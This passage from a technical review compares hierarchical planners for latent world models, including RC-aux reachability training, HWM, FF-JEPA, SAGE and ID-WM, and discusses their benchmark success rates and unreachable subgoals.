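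In the small grid, this excludes the wall cell because the agent has never been inside the wall. As long as all the memories come from the current environment, the map can't contain a permanently infeasible target. But it can contain a temporarily infeasible one, such as the agent's memory of the moment before it picked up the sword.

Memory does not correct the distance estimates either. The cells on each side of the wall in the top row are both real, but if the estimator puts them two steps apart, the map contains a false shortcut between them. Eysenbach and colleagues combined the predictions of several estimators to make such errors less likely.

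*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents Director, an agent that generates its goals but restricts their form. An autoencoder compresses each latent state into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. Every eight steps, a high-level policy picks a code, and a decoder turns it into a latent state that serves as the goal. A low-level policy earns reward for making the agent's state similar to that goal.

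The decoder outputs a goal for each of the 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible codes, including those that never occurred in training. It also does not take the current state into account, so it can output a goal that is unreachable from that state. The 2019 LEAP agent had the same weakness.

Director protects against unreachable goals differently. Its high-level policy learns from the rewards that follow when the low-level policy pursues a goal in imagined futures. If the agent never reaches the goal, the goal is credited only with the rewards the agent collects while trying. Skipper and LEAP instead assume that the agent will arrive. But Director needs a reward for the task, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists it among the methods that cannot take on a new task without further training.

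### Near in latent space, far in steps

Planners that work from an image of the goal have no task reward to learn from. They usually rank plans by the distance between latent states. This distance can be very different from the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other.

In the top row of the small grid, the cells just left and just right of the wall are two columns apart. Pictures of the agent in these cells differ in only a few pixels, and training a model to predict the next state does little to make their latent states very different. But the agent needs ten moves to get from one cell to the other through the door.

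Let *D\**(*s*, *g*) be the smallest number of steps in which any policy can get from state *s* to state *g*, or infinity if none can. Unlike ordinary distance, *D\** depends on direction, because the agent cannot undo some steps. It also determines whether the agent can reach *g* within the planner's step limit. The cell across the wall is out of reach with a limit of eight steps and within reach with a limit of ten, but its latent distance is the same in both cases.

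### Training the latent space on reachability

In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the two kinds of distance match more closely. Their method, RC-aux, keeps LeWorldModel's architecture but changes its training in two ways.

The first change concerns prediction. LeWorldModel normally trains on one-step predictions, but a planner uses it for several steps in a row. RC-aux therefore feeds the model's own predictions back in during training and penalises the error at every step:

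loss = *w*₁ × |error after 1 step|² + … + *w*ₖ × |error after *k* steps|²

The second change adds a small network *R*(*z*, *z′*, *h*), which estimates the probability that the agent can get from *z* to *z′* within *h* steps. Its training labels come from recorded trajectories. If the agent reaches *z′* Δ steps after *z* in a recording, the label is 1 when *h* is at least Δ and 0 otherwise. For example, if the agent walks from the left of the wall to the right in ten steps, the label for that pair of states is 0 when *h* is eight and 1 when *h* is ten or more. Pairs of states from different recordings always have the label 0.

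It is essential that some pairs from the same recording are labelled 0. Otherwise, every pair from the same recording would be labelled 1 and every pair from different recordings 0. The network could then fit all its labels by recognising which states belong to the same recording and ignore the budget.

This training also adjusts the encoder, so it changes the latent space. The network is trained on predicted starting states as well as recorded ones, because the planner will apply it to predicted states.

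*R* estimates much the same quantity as the feasibility evaluator of Zhao and colleagues, but it learns from whole recordings instead of one transition at a time. This makes its labels less reliable, because a label can be 0 when a short route exists but the recording took a longer one. Li and colleagues bound this error. If the fastest recorded route between two states is never more than *c* times as long as the shortest possible one, a target that no recording reaches within *h* steps is more than *h*/*c* steps away. With *c* = 2 and a budget of eight steps, such a target could be only five steps away.

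The bound does not cover pairs of states from different recordings, which are labelled 0 even if the states are neighbours. Zhao and colleagues also pair states from different episodes, but their learning rule can detect that the agent can get from one to the other.

### Using reachability during the search

The same network can help to choose between plans. For a plan of *H* steps, the planner asks at each predicted state before the last whether the agent could reach the goal in the steps that remain. It takes the highest answer, *R*, and computes

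cost = latent distance to goal × (1 − λ × *R*)

A small lower limit keeps the second factor above zero. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary planner. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.85 for the Wall task.

Suppose the goal is across the wall. One plan ends beside the wall, with a distance of 1 and an *R* of 0.1, and another goes through the door, with a distance of 3 and an *R* of 0.9. Their costs are 0.92 and 0.71, so the planner chooses the plan through the door. At this setting, a plan with *R* = 1 can have a lower cost than one with *R* = 0 even if its latent distance is up to 6.7 times as large. At 0.35, the setting for three of the other tasks, the limit is about 1.5 times.

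The formula does not protect against a model that predicts impossible moves. In the earlier example of five moves right along the top row, the model predicts that the third move carries the agent across the wall. The exit is two moves away from that predicted cell, and two steps remain, so *R* should be close to 1. The predicted final distance is also close to zero, so the plan scores very well. Detecting this kind of error requires a check on the actions, such as the round-trip check.

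Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel that had extra standard training. Each figure is the success rate over 250 episodes.

| Task | Ordinary extra training | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| PushT | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The two clear gains are in the tasks with walls between rooms, where latent distance is most misleading. In Reacher and Cube, success varied by six to eight percentage points between groups of 50 episodes, so the gains there may be noise.

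Reachability accounts for less than half of the improvement on Wall. Training on longer predictions alone raised success to 69.6%, and adding the reachability labels raised it to 74.8%. The rest of the improvement came from using *R* in the search. In TwoRoom, the labels alone produced most of the gain.

Li and colleagues also replaced *R* with a network that predicts the number of steps between two states, but success on Wall was then only 63.6%, lower than with longer predictions alone. Training a network to predict whether a target can be reached within a particular budget seems to be more useful, at least here. All these figures are success rates, so they do not show how often *R* wrongly classifies a target as reachable.

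### Subgoals close enough for latent distance to work

Another option is to keep the ordinary latent distance and give the planner only nearby targets. Two states a few steps apart are less likely to have a long detour between them, so the latent distance only has to be accurate over short ranges.

Four planners from 2026 propose only subgoals that can be reached. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced HWM in April. FF-JEPA (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026, *FF-JEPA*) appeared in June, and SAGE (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026, *SAGE*) in July. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ID-WM in October. Each paper compares its planner with one that aims directly for the final goal.

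| Planner | Task | Success without subgoals | Success with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWM | Unfamiliar mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |
| FF-JEPA | Robot walking through a simulated basement | 5% | 91% |
| SAGE | PushT, goal 150 steps away | 5% | 65% |
| SAGE | Cube, goal 150 steps away | 21% | 67% |
| ID-WM | PushT, random start and goal | 21% | 77% |

Extra search does not explain the gains. When Zhou and colleagues let the planner without subgoals replan three times as often, which took about as much time as ID-WM, its success rate rose only from 21% to 28%.

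Masip and colleagues found some evidence that the latent space is less critical when targets are nearby. They measured how closely latent distance to the end of a demonstration tracked the number of remaining steps. In PushT, the world model that worked best with FF-JEPA had the weakest correlation of the four they tried, 0.33. They suggest that the subgoals supply the long-range direction, so latent distance needs to be correct only locally. In the basement, however, the best model also had the strongest correlation, 0.80.

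### Searching over jumps

HWM and ID-WM both search for a chain of subgoals that ends near the goal, then run a second search for the actions. They differ in what the first search varies.

HWM searches over *macro-actions*, short codes that each stand for a sequence of actions. One network learns to compress recorded action sequences into codes, and the large-step world model learns to predict the state that follows each code. For the robot arm, a code has four numbers. An unrestricted search could choose numbers unlike any from training, for which the model's predictions would be meaningless. HWM therefore stores the last 4,096 codes from training and keeps each number between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values.

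This limits the codes to familiar ones without accounting for the current state. A code for "half a metre to the right" is familiar even next to a wall, so HWM depends on the model to predict that the wall stops the agent.

ID-WM's upper model is a diffusion model that takes the current state and random noise, rather than a high-level action, and outputs a state that the agent could be in 25 steps later. Its training examples are pairs of states 25 steps apart in a recording. The same state and noise always produce the same output, so CEM can search for a sequence of five noise vectors that leads from the current state to somewhere near the goal.

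Here the current state does limit what the planner can propose. The model has no example of going from a state with the sword to one without it, because none of the recordings contain one. Skipper's generator was also trained on later states, but it still proposed some unreachable ones, and a diffusion model can generalise wrongly too.

The search may also settle on unusual noise that produces unrealistic jumps. To prevent this, ID-WM penalizes every noise component whose absolute value exceeds 2. LEAP uses a similar penalty, but each of its codes stands for the same image wherever the agent is. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, planning succeeded more often with the penalty than without it.

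In some environments, noise samples can lead to invalid or unreachable states, although the paper describes every sample as leading to a valid, reachable one. Aithal and colleagues found that diffusion models can fill the gaps between clusters of examples. Suppose that within one jump an agent could either pick up a sword or leave it, and that a different noise vector produces each result. Some vectors between these two then produce a state in which the agent half holds the sword. These vectors may lie near the centre of the noise distribution, where the penalty is zero. In PushT the problem is probably small, since the block can be in almost any position.

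ID-WM did much better than HWM in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, but the size of the difference is uncertain. They had to rebuild HWM because its code for this world model was not public. On PushT problems using images, with the goal 75 steps away, ID-WM solved 50% and their version of HWM solved 14%, but the original HWM paper reports 61%. When start and goal were random, ID-WM solved only 26% of problems using images, compared with 77% using numerical states.

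### Predicting the next subgoal directly

FF-JEPA and SAGE train a network to predict the state a successful recording would reach a short time later, and use that prediction as the subgoal instead of running the upper search.

FF-JEPA learns to predict subgoals from demonstrations of the task that don't record the actions. Its predictor takes the current latent state and an instruction, such as "go to the green door in the lobby", and outputs the next three subgoals, spaced 15 or 25 steps apart. A separately trained world model finds actions that lead to the first subgoal. The agent carries out those actions, then predicts new subgoals from the state it reaches.

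Masip and colleagues argue that each subgoal is reachable because the training examples lie along real trajectories. But a predictor trained on reachable states may still predict unreachable ones. One version of their predictor outputs the average of the possible next states. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, that average may lie inside the obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that this version can propose unreachable states when several routes are possible. Their other version uses diffusion to sample one route at a time.

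The averaging version did better in manipulation tasks. It succeeded in 89% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten kitchen tasks for a robot arm, compared with 83% for the diffusion version. The diffusion version did better in the basement, with 91% against 82%. The planner without subgoals received a picture of the goal but no demonstrations, so its 5% in the table reflects both a different method and less information about the task. An imitation policy trained on the same demonstrations, including their actions, reached 95% on LIBERO-Goal and 65% in the basement.

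SAGE's predictor takes as input an image of the goal, the number of steps to the goal and the length of the next jump. It is trained to predict the latent state that the recording reached after a jump of that length. A second network then proposes action sequences that suit the predicted subgoal, and the world model chooses among them and refines them.

In PushT with the goal 150 steps away, SAGE's subgoals improved planning more than its action proposals did. An ordinary search for actions succeeded in 5% of problems when it aimed for the final goal and 59% when it aimed for SAGE's subgoals. Adding the action proposals raised this only to 65%. When the planner used those proposals but scored them against the final goal, it succeeded in 7%. On longer LIBERO tasks, SAGE succeeded in 49% and 58% of full episodes in two sets of tasks, while the planner without subgoals succeeded in none.

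In these tests, SAGE had access to the number of steps the recording took to reach the goal. ID-WM does not need this number, which a person usually cannot supply when giving a robot a picture of a tidy table.

### How often the subgoals are out of reach

None of these papers reports what share of the proposed subgoals the agent could not reach. They measure task success, which can rise even if many subgoals are unreachable, because all four planners replan. Task success can also stay low when every subgoal is reachable, if the robot lacks the skill to get there.

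Zhou and colleagues show pictures of 100 generated states at a time. The states look plausible, and they spread out as the allowed number of steps grows. But a state can look plausible even if the agent can't reach it in 25 steps. One could test this in a simulator by sending the agent toward each generated state and counting how often it arrives. Cheng and colleagues also describe their subgoals as reachable, based on success rates.

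*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* is more open about the problem. It distinguishes invalid plans from valid plans whose subgoals the lower planner cannot reach, and reports that the second kind occurs. For instance, a subgoal may require a detour when the lower planner can only move straight towards its target. The problem grew when macro-actions were encoded with more numbers, because longer codes could represent more complicated movements. The evidence for this is indirect, namely that the planned actions became less similar to an expert's as the codes grew. Four numbers worked best for the robot arm.

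One experiment comes closer to measuring the harm from unreachable subgoals. When people supplied a picture of the robot at the right grasping point as the subgoal, HWM succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. With its own subgoals, it moved the cup successfully in 70% of trials and the box in 60%. Better subgoals could add perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points, though blurred or badly timed subgoals may account for some of that difference.

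Masip and colleagues counted how often the robot in the basement got stuck, which they defined as moving less than 20 cm over five rounds of planning while still far from the goal.

| Subgoal predictor | Episodes in which the robot gets stuck | Share of these in which it frees itself |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 27% | 47% |
| Diffusion | 22% | 78% |

The averaging predictor always gives the same subgoal for the same view, so a robot pushing against a wall may keep pushing until its time runs out. About 88% of its failures ended that way. The diffusion predictor draws a new subgoal in each round, and eventually one may lead away from the wall. Sampling four or eight subgoals and choosing the best worked no better than sampling one, so the benefit seems to come from varying the subgoal between rounds, not from choosing among several.

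The world model was partly at fault. It predicted progress where the wall blocked the robot, possibly because collisions were rare in its training data. Although 62% of the recordings contained a collision, only 1.6% of the frames did, so a model that always predicted free movement would rarely have been wrong.

With the averaging predictor, the pusher left the camera's view in 29% of PushT episodes. The predicted subgoals kept showing it beside the block, and the agent did not recover. These subgoals may have been reachable, since nothing suggests that the pusher could not return. But the latent state no longer contained the pusher's position, so the planner could not work out how to bring the pusher back.

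Both cases show a limit of training on recorded jumps. A recording proves that somebody got from one state to the other in 15 or 25 steps, but the agent's own planner may be unable to do the same.

### The price of short jumps

Subgoals spaced closer together are easier to reach, but a distant goal needs more of them. Whether closer spacing helps depends on how the planner finds its subgoals.

Shorter jumps worked better in SAGE. Cheng and colleagues compared jump lengths on 50 PushT problems at each distance. The last jump was slightly longer when 15 did not divide the distance evenly.

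| Steps to the goal | Jumps of 25 steps | Jumps of 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 76% | 86% |
| 125 | 62% | 80% |
| 150 | 48% | 60% |

SAGE doesn't check the camera image until the end of each jump, so shorter jumps give it more chances to correct mistakes. They also require more planning, since a journey of 150 steps needs ten searches instead of six.

The opposite happened in ID-WM when the jumps became very short. On PushT with additional training data, it solved 96% of problems with five jumps of 25 steps, but only 6% with 25 jumps of five steps, which cover the same total distance. ID-WM must find the whole chain before it moves, and each predicted subgoal is the starting point for the next, so a longer chain makes the search harder and lets errors build up. SAGE avoids this by predicting one subgoal at a time. HWM, which also searches for chains, showed a similar pattern. Its success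 on the longest maze routes rose from 50% with jumps of six steps to 78% with jumps of 12, then fell slightly with longer ones.

A chain of reachable subgoals can also be a poor route. In a medium-sized maze, ID-WM's successful trips took 164 steps on average, while those of HIQL, an agent with a learned value function, took 34. ID-WM scores a chain only by how close its last state is to the goal, so this score does not favor shorter chains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a learned value function could replace it.

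### Useful subgoals that are missing from the data

A planner that proposes only subgoals that its data support may miss a good one that nobody recorded. If every recording in the small grid stops at the door, a planner that chooses among recorded states cannot propose a cell beyond the door.

Zhou and colleagues reply that their model learns only local jumps, which the search can combine into paths that no recording contains. If one recording leads to the door and another leads from the door to the exit, ID-WM can join them. In PushT, it found two plans for the same problem, one turning the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

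This answers part of the objection. The order of the jumps can be new, but each jump must still resemble something in the data. In ID-WM's experiments, adding shifted and rotated copies of the PushT recordings raised success with random goals from 77% to 100%. The original data had evidently lacked jumps, or the actions for them, that the planner needed.

FF-JEPA has less freedom, because it predicts what a demonstrator would do next instead of searching for a route. Masip and colleagues did not test it on instructions outside its training set, but it may need only a few demonstrations to learn a new task. With a tenth of the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, between one and seven per task, the predictor kept a considerable part of its ability.

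Data collection can also include states that a perfect demonstration would never visit. For the LIBERO tasks, Cheng and colleagues used a scripted controller to record 10,000 episodes for each of the two task sets. They disturbed the controller with noise and short bursts of random actions, and it then had to recover and finish the task. The recordings therefore include recoveries from mistakes, which a planner needs when it fails to reach a subgoal.
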